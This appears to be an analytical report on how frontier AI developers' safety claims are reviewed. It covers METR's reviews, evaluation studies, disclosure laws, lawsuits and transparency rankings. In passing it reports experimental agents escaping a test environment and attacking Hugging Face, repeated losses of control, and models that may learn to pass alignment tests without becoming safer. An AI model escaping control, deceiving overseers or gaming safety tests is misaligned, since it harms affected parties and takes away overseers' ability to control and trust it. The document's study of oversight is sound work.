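METR still corrected the public record on one point. In the public August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.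 The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, surely much less than the uncertainty in an estimate like this.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. The disagreement about the threshold matters more for checking whether Anthropic follows its own policy.

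### Why the index found no independent review

The Future of Life Institute's July index recorded no independent review of evaluations at any of the nine companies it covers. This seems to contradict METR's work, and timing doesn't explain the discrepancy, because METR had published three of its reviews by June 3, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. METR had also assessed the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot with those companies described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

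This is probably because these reviews have a different subject. METR mostly examined whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about risk. It did not certify that the tests in a system card were well designed, that staff had run them as described, or that the published scores were correct. To check those things, a reviewer would need the test questions, the model's answers and the grading records, and might rerun part of the work. METR did look at samples of test data in 2025, but only as one part of judging Anthropic's argument.

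METR came closer to such a review in October 2025, when it reviewed OpenAI's methodology for one release, the two open-weight gpt-oss models. Most figures in the system cards of current flagship models, such as refusal rates and biology scores, have had no comparable check.

Outside testing only partly verifies developers' safety claims. For example, AISI's result supports OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, but AISI tested on its own network and did not check OpenAI's ExploitBench scores.

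### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected the reports and searched public documents for signs that companies or policymakers had responded to them.

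| Step | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with an adequate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 |

The researchers judged hazards by the developers' own safety frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss the 211 findings as concerns it never shared. They counted a response as adequate only if the company had publicly described a specific, proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or restricted access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. By that standard, 86% of the significant-risk findings had no adequate response.

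Companies may have acted on some of the problems in that 86%, because a developer can fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found it. For example, OpenAI fixed the missing refusals that SecureBio reported in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the fix would not have met the study's standard if only SecureBio had described it.

If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share with no fix at all would fall to 43%, which would still be worrying. No one outside the companies, including the study's researchers, can establish the true figure. That is a good argument for companies to reply publicly to each serious finding.

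Governments responded visibly to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and draw on those industries to recommend formal arrangements for access, responses, repairs, verification and follow-up. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation generally can't require them, although compulsory audits could change that.

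### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies embed outside evaluators among their staff, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The critic SE Gyges replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't do the job Anthropic has given it, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw.

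The point about authority is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors over a report it dislikes, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Even if it never does, METR's staff know that a very damaging report might lose them that access. Publicly ending it would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a law would.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's conditions about equity and dependence don't obviously cover friendships or shared offices. METR's evaluators now also work in Anthropic's building with Anthropic's equipment. This is hard to avoid if they are to see internal systems, but it makes them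 more dependent on Anthropic.

METR's record is partial evidence of its independence. It has said publicly that Anthropic miscounted a survey, that Anthropic's misalignment evidence was far from adequate, and that the company might have crossed a threshold without recognising it. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence would probably have been gentler. Still, METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all five reviews, and it has not yet had to tell the public that a model was too dangerous to use, which would be a much harder test of its independence.

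Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so it has an interest in how people define the job.

### Publishing the evidence or auditing it in private

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving personal views, argues that the discussion of auditing has started in the wrong place, because an auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false and AI companies rarely make such claims about losing control of their models. An auditor could check a statement that human experts review 40% of the changes to a company's training code, but would find almost nothing to check in a statement like "Our monitoring is robust."

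Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own views.

Cotra expects three benefits from this. Companies could copy safety methods that work. They now learn about these mainly from one another's publications, because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company staff do, could join the debate. The public could judge the evaluators. An evaluator that has to show its evidence and methods can't easily hide a careless investigation, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. The accusations against Delve, whose clients'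 SOC 2 reports were confidential, illustrate this last point.

Cotra admits that METR's own work falls short of this ideal. For its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as METR could. Readers of the November assessment of Anthropic clearly could not do this.

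The case for confidential audits starts with the usual reasons for withholding evidence. Anthropic argues that some of the evidence could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't tell how much of a redaction serves safety and how much protects the company's business.

Confidentiality probably also gets reviewers better material. In 2025, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted draft of an internal critique and interview key employees. Staff might write a blander critique if they expected competitors and journalists to read all of it. A reviewer who sees everything can also report whether confidential evidence strengthens or weakens a claim. METR did this with the monitoring examples and the factor of 1.97, and could have made neither finding from public documents alone.

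These are good reasons for private access, but weak reasons for hiding the conclusions or the fact that material was redacted. They also apply more to some evidence than to other evidence. Anonymised answers to Anthropic's staff survey, for example, would probably help a rival very little, and publishing them would have let anyone spot the miscounted response. Details of how Anthropic trains its next model are much harder to release safely. An evaluator can distinguish between the two and, if its contract allows, say publicly when it thinks a company has redacted too much.

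## What does the law require developers to disclose?

A law can require disclosure even from a company that would rather publish nothing, whereas METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic invited it. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China all have disclosure rules for advanced AI, although the government usually receives much more information than the public does.

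| Rules | Who they cover | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Safety framework, and a summary of risk tests for each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York: RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same developers | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
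| Illinois: SB 315 | Large developers | Safety framework, and a redacted audit report from 2028 | Incident reports |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Summary of training data, and sometimes a short version of the risk report | Full framework and risk report, and serious incidents |
| China: filing rules | Public AI services that could influence public opinion | Basic details of each approved service | Safety assessment and test results |

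### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls it the first state bill on catastrophic AI risks to become law. It is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. That would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about 116 days. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

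Smaller developers of these models must publish only basic facts about each one, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report, so companies that already published cards on launch day had little to change.

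The law requires summaries but does not mention test questions, graders or the number of runs. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model contributes by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most of the scores for self-harm, child safety and political bias in system cards are therefore voluntary. System cards for agents are also voluntary if the company that sells the agent did not train the model behind it.

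Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that some companies had quietly dropped promises. Doing that now might break the law, but SB 53 doesn't define "material", and a court could define it more strictly than Zhu did.

Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

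### What California keeps confidential

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public. The final law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so it provides none of the general public reporting on internal models that Charnock and colleagues propose.

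Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

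### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act applies from January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois requires more than California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that lawmakers modelled it on those two states' laws. The main addition is a yearly audit of large developers' safety practices by an independent third party, which *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) presents as the new standard. The audits start in 2028,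 and companies must publish a redacted version of the report.

Illinois's annual audits address a weakness of California's SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The Illinois audits take place whether or not anyone reports a problem, but how much they reveal will depend on their scope and on how much the companies redact.

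### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documents ready for regulators. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶.

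The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. Under its safety chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model. The developer publishes shortened versions only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken its safeguards. European customers may therefore be unable to read much of what the AI Office knows about a model.

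Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds the developers it covers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

China regulates AI services offered to the public more than the models themselves. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities before it launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The authorities can order a company that breaks the rules to correct the problem or suspend the service.

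China's official technical requirements from 2024 set pass marks for the assessment. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Each set must have at least 500 questions. The requirements therefore limit both unsafe answers and over-refusal, which the American laws do not. But many of the forbidden subjects are political, and a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it can help someone develop a biological weapon.

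Companies don't have to publish their scores, which helps explain why so few Chinese models have public safety results.

### Is a false safety claim illegal?

California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about a frontier model's catastrophic risk or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Breaking either ban is a civil violation, not a crime. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

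If a company claims that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests about biological weapons but knows that the true figure is 60%, SB 53 probably applies. The law doesn't cover the same claim about eating disorders. An honest mistake that the company soon corrects, such as the mislabelled figures in Anthropic's Fable 5 card, would probably fall under the good-faith exception.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lied would break the law but not face this penalty.

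Older consumer laws cover many more kinds of statements. California's Unfair Competition Law bans misleading business practices in general, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A company that repeats a misleading claim to many customers could plausibly commit 400 violations, which would bring the maximum penalty to $1 million.

### The first alleged breaches

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It said OpenAI broke its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.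 The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

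OpenAI's position is weakest on timing, because it explained its reading of the framework in the new model's safety report when it could have clarified the framework before the release. But the dispute also shows that a promise the company wrote itself may be hard to enforce. If a court finds that a vague commitment has two reasonable readings, the company can choose the less demanding one.

The most serious case so far relies on older laws. California opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena seeking information from OpenAI. The state sued in November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance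 laws, not SB 53.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

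The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that is true, the state received much less, even with a subpoena, than METR has received by invitation at Anthropic.

No court has ruled on these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. The spokesperson added that the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to do so.

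The older laws may suit the state better because they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, while SB 53 provides only for financial penalties against developers. Other states are also acting without an AI disclosure law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored safety warnings and put children at risk.

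### What the Carnegie Endowment recommends

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others. The guide describes a dilemma for lawmakers, in which AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims.

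The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step that others should follow. It recommends that California build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies three early decisions that could shape the system for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

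The recommendation on incidents seems the most urgent because SB 53's definition of an incident leaves out so much. ARI's criticism about verification also still applies. SB 53 gives officials summaries and incident reports but no right to test a model themselves, so they can verify little without a subpoena or a company's cooperation.

Deciding which models to cover is also difficult because a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. An early draft let the Attorney General update the definitions, according to FPF, but under the final law the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

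Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Among the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and Michael Chen at the Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, an adviser, is now at OpenAI.

### The White House accord

No comparable federal law exists. Congress is considering a broad AI bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on September 29, 2026.

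Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some in December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

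| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

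A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the auditor doesn't have to finish by any set date. The accord states no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The auditors report to the board committee, so customers may never see what they find.

Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, raises a further objection in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), which is that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' own work.

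Schellman sells this kind of audit and certified Anthropic's management of AI, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The objection is still sound, and the accusations against Delve show the risk when an auditor is too close to the company it audits. But accreditation alone would be a poor test of who is qualified, because METR and SecureBio found problems that an auditor of management processes would probably have missed. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and professional auditors have different skills, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

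### Do legal duties improve disclosure?

Critics of disclosure laws fear that companies will publish only what the law requires, and that their lawyers will word it as safely as possible. SB 53 leaves plenty of room for this, because a large developer could probably meet its transparency duty in a few pages, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. After the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

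So far, the leading companies' cards show little sign of getting shorter. Anthropic published its very long card for Fable 5 five months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's cards still include results that the law doesn't require. But these companies have customers and researchers who expect long cards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a more reluctant company would do.

The case for a legal duty is strongest for companies that are reluctant to disclose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. At least in California, a developer can now be fined if it stops safety reporting. Even a report with little detail gives outsiders a dated statement to compare with later events.

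China's compulsory tests have produced very few public results, which suggests that a legal duty to test has to include a duty to publish. Specific requirements would also help prevent formulaic reports. A law could require developers to report the number of test questions, which safeguards were on and the margin of error, without exposing anything useful to an attacker.

Lawsuits may do more than disclosure laws to make companies guarded. In November 2026, four campaign groups sued five AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing on how much harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause.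 SB 53's good-faith exception protects developers that make honest mistakes, but it doesn't keep their accurate warnings from being used against them in court.

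## What do transparency rankings measure?

Few customers or legislators have time to compare hundreds of pages of system cards, so some researchers and campaigners turn companies' disclosures into scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures how much a company has made public. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, experts grade how responsibly a company behaves, so a company can do well on one index and badly on the other.

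### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT. The index has 34 indicators about what went into the model, such as data and computing power. It has 30 about the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 about what happens after release.

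The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own flagship models, and seven did, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent built on Claude. The remaining ten, including Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score.

Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to send a first reply, and many followed up with emails and meetings. These exchanges raised scores by nearly ten points on average, about twice the gap between Anthropic (46) and Google (41) in the final ranking.

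### Why the averages are hard to compare

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in December 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. The team began asking companies for reports, and companies used them to publish information they had previously kept private.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made several of the others stricter. It also changed which companies it assessed, and gave low scores to all four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney.

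Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies that the team scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of roughly six points instead of 17. That smaller drop may partly reflect the stricter indicators.

Direct comparisons are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that the delay drew attention from British lawmakers.

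The 2025 scores describe models that are now old, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Wan and colleagues expect developers to be more open about training data in the 2026 edition, because EU law now requires a public summary of it.

### The results that matter for safety

| Indicator | Companies with the point, out of 13 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published risk test results at launch | 4 | Yes | Yes |
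| Released what outsiders need to repeat the risk tests | 1 (IBM) | No | No |
| Released what outsiders need to repeat tests of safeguards | 0 | No | No |
| Named its outside risk evaluators | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosed the terms of outside testing before release | 2 | No | No |
| Reported overlap between training and test data | 0 | No | No |
| Described how it prevents theft of the model | 8 | Yes | Yes |

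Twelve of the 13 companies published results for their models' capabilities, but only four did so for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help companies sell their models, while risk results could be used in lawsuits against them.

Almost no developers earned the points for repeatability, partly because a developer has to release the code and prompts for every risk test. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes Anthropic's defence that it used some public tests but kept others private because their contents could be dangerous or could end up in a future model's training data. Anthropic scored zero, the same as a company that releases nothing. OpenAI had released code for many of its benchmarks, but Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that it also scored zero because the code did not cover tests such as its simulated network attacks.

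Both companies named their outside evaluators but did not disclose the terms, such as who controlled publication and whether anyone was paid. The figure of two in the table comes from subtraction using the scores for the whole risk category, which imply that only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned this point. A company could also earn it by stating that no outsider had tested its model, so the two points don't necessarily mean that outsiders tested both models.

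No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests. This matters because a model can score well by remembering answers. Suppose a model saw 20 of a test's 100 questions in training. If it gets all of those right and half of the other 80, it will score 60%, although it scores only 50% on unfamiliar questions. The indicator is also strict, since a company must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. A company that reported it for only a few major tests would get no credit, even though readers would learn something useful.

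Eight companies earned the transparency point for model theft, which a company can get either by describing specific protections or by admitting that it has none. Neither disclosure would show an outsider whether a skilled thief could steal the model. The result is therefore compatible with the Future of Life Institute's complaint that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

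### Why Anthropic lost the bug-bounty point

OpenAI earned the point for a public bug bounty, but Anthropic did not, even though its entry describes a current bounty that covered Claude Opus 4. The scorers explained, "Terms of bug bounty are not public."

To earn this point, a company must publish which flaws qualify, which don't, how to report one and what it pays. The decision therefore depended on whether the rules were public. The scorers did not object to Anthropic choosing its participants, so a company with an invitation-only bounty could apparently earn the point by publishing its terms.

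A developer could also earn the point by disclosing that it has no bug bounty. Anthropic would have scored higher if it had cancelled its programme and said so, though this would not have made its models safer.

Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic the point for safe harbour even though the company's promise not to sue researchers excludes tests of how its models behave. Anthropic got the point because it had made the exclusion clear. It also earned the point for its policy on reporting flaws, and the category scores imply that OpenAI earned both points too.

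Anthropic has since made bounty rules public on HackerOne, so the reason for the lost point may no longer apply.

### How the safety index works

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for its July 2026 index and sent them a 35-question survey, which five of them answered. It then gave the evidence to seven experts in AI research, governance and policy. They graded each company from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

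Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the C is probably correct.

| Company | Transparency index, December 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not graded |
| Writer | 72 | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ |
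| Google | 41 | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | C |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | F |
| xAI | 14 | F |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- |

(Amazon scored 39 and Midjourney 14 on the transparency index, and the institute graded neither. One passage in the transparency paper gives Anthropic 43, but the published average works only with 46.)

### Being open and being safe

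IBM scored 95, the highest score in the transparency index's history. The company earned every point for data and computing power, including those for energy and water use, and disclosed that its model cost about $10 million. The safety index leaves IBM out because it focuses on companies with the most capable models. The 95 is not a safety grade, and it doesn't imply that IBM would get an A from the seven experts.

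The index gives a point for publishing risk results, regardless of how well the model did. IBM, for example, reported scores of 0.84 for substance abuse and 0.87 for deception on a test where higher is better. It earned the point, and would have earned it with scores of 0.2.

Anthropic earned a transparency point for publishing its danger thresholds, the levels of capability at which it would strengthen its protections. The safety index's experts also considered what companies had promised to do, and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. A company can weaken such a pledge without becoming less open.

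Among the eight companies ranked for both transparency and safety, DeepSeek is the clearest example. It releases its model's weights and disclosed more about computing power than any company except IBM and Writer, but it earned none of the seven points for monitoring its model after release. It came fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety.

Otherwise the two rankings are fairly similar. Careful companies may also tend to be open, but part of the similarity comes from the method. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little, so a secretive company with excellent safeguards would probably get a poor grade. The Institute also has to assume that official reports are true.

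### Does effort raise the score?

Companies that wrote their own transparency reports averaged 54 points, while those that left the researchers to write them averaged 25. A company's staff know things that outsiders can't find, such as how many people work on each part of a model. They can also learn what the scorers want. Almost all of IBM's answers, for instance, followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied.

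Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort considerably affects scores. But they point out that the reports make new information public, which is the purpose of the index. They also suspect that companies unwilling to write a report are more secretive in general. To check, they looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or the model's weights. Companies with their own reports scored an average of 4.6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5.

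That gap is much smaller than 54 to 25, so much of the difference probably comes from taking part. A low score is weaker evidence of secrecy for a company that didn't take part than for one that did.

### Should every indicator count equally?

The transparency index gives one point each for disclosing water use and publishing risk tests. A buyer worried about dangerous capabilities would weight these very differently. Anthropic raised a similar objection during scoring. When the index's team asked for the most popular outside products built on Claude, the company replied that it was "unclear how this relates to AI safety".

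The objection is fair if people use the total as a safety score, but the index also serves readers who care about copyright, workers or the environment. It reports results by topic, so readers can choose their own weights. Anthropic earned only three of the 34 points for data, computing power and other resources. On the other 66 indicators, it earned 43 points (65%) and IBM earned 61 (92%). Leaving out the resource indicators makes Anthropic look much more open, though still well behind IBM.

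The safety index has the opposite problem, because its experts choose their own weights within each area. One might give the most weight to tests for biological weapons and another to bug bounties. The institute argues that this lets experts emphasise what matters most, but accepts that it makes grading less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of As and Fs.

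### The publishers' views

The Future of Life Institute's own priorities affect the grades. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could be completely open about its models and still oppose that policy.

One of the index's six areas covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in it. Without this area, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, which is a B-. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject, but argues that companies urgently need such plans. Readers who don't share that concern can look at the other five grades.

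Sneha Revanur, one of the seven experts on the index's panel, founded Encode, the group that sponsored California's SB 53. The index grades companies partly on their attitude to safety laws, and its reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing that bill. The institute says it chose panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Since individual grades are secret, outsiders can't check whether Revanur graded that area or, if she did, whether it affected the result.

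The transparency index discloses that its authors have ties of their own. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the team had finalised all the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's work. Readers can also see the company's answer and the scorers' reason for each score, as in the bug-bounty case. The safety index publishes its evidence in similar detail, but not how each expert turned it into a grade.
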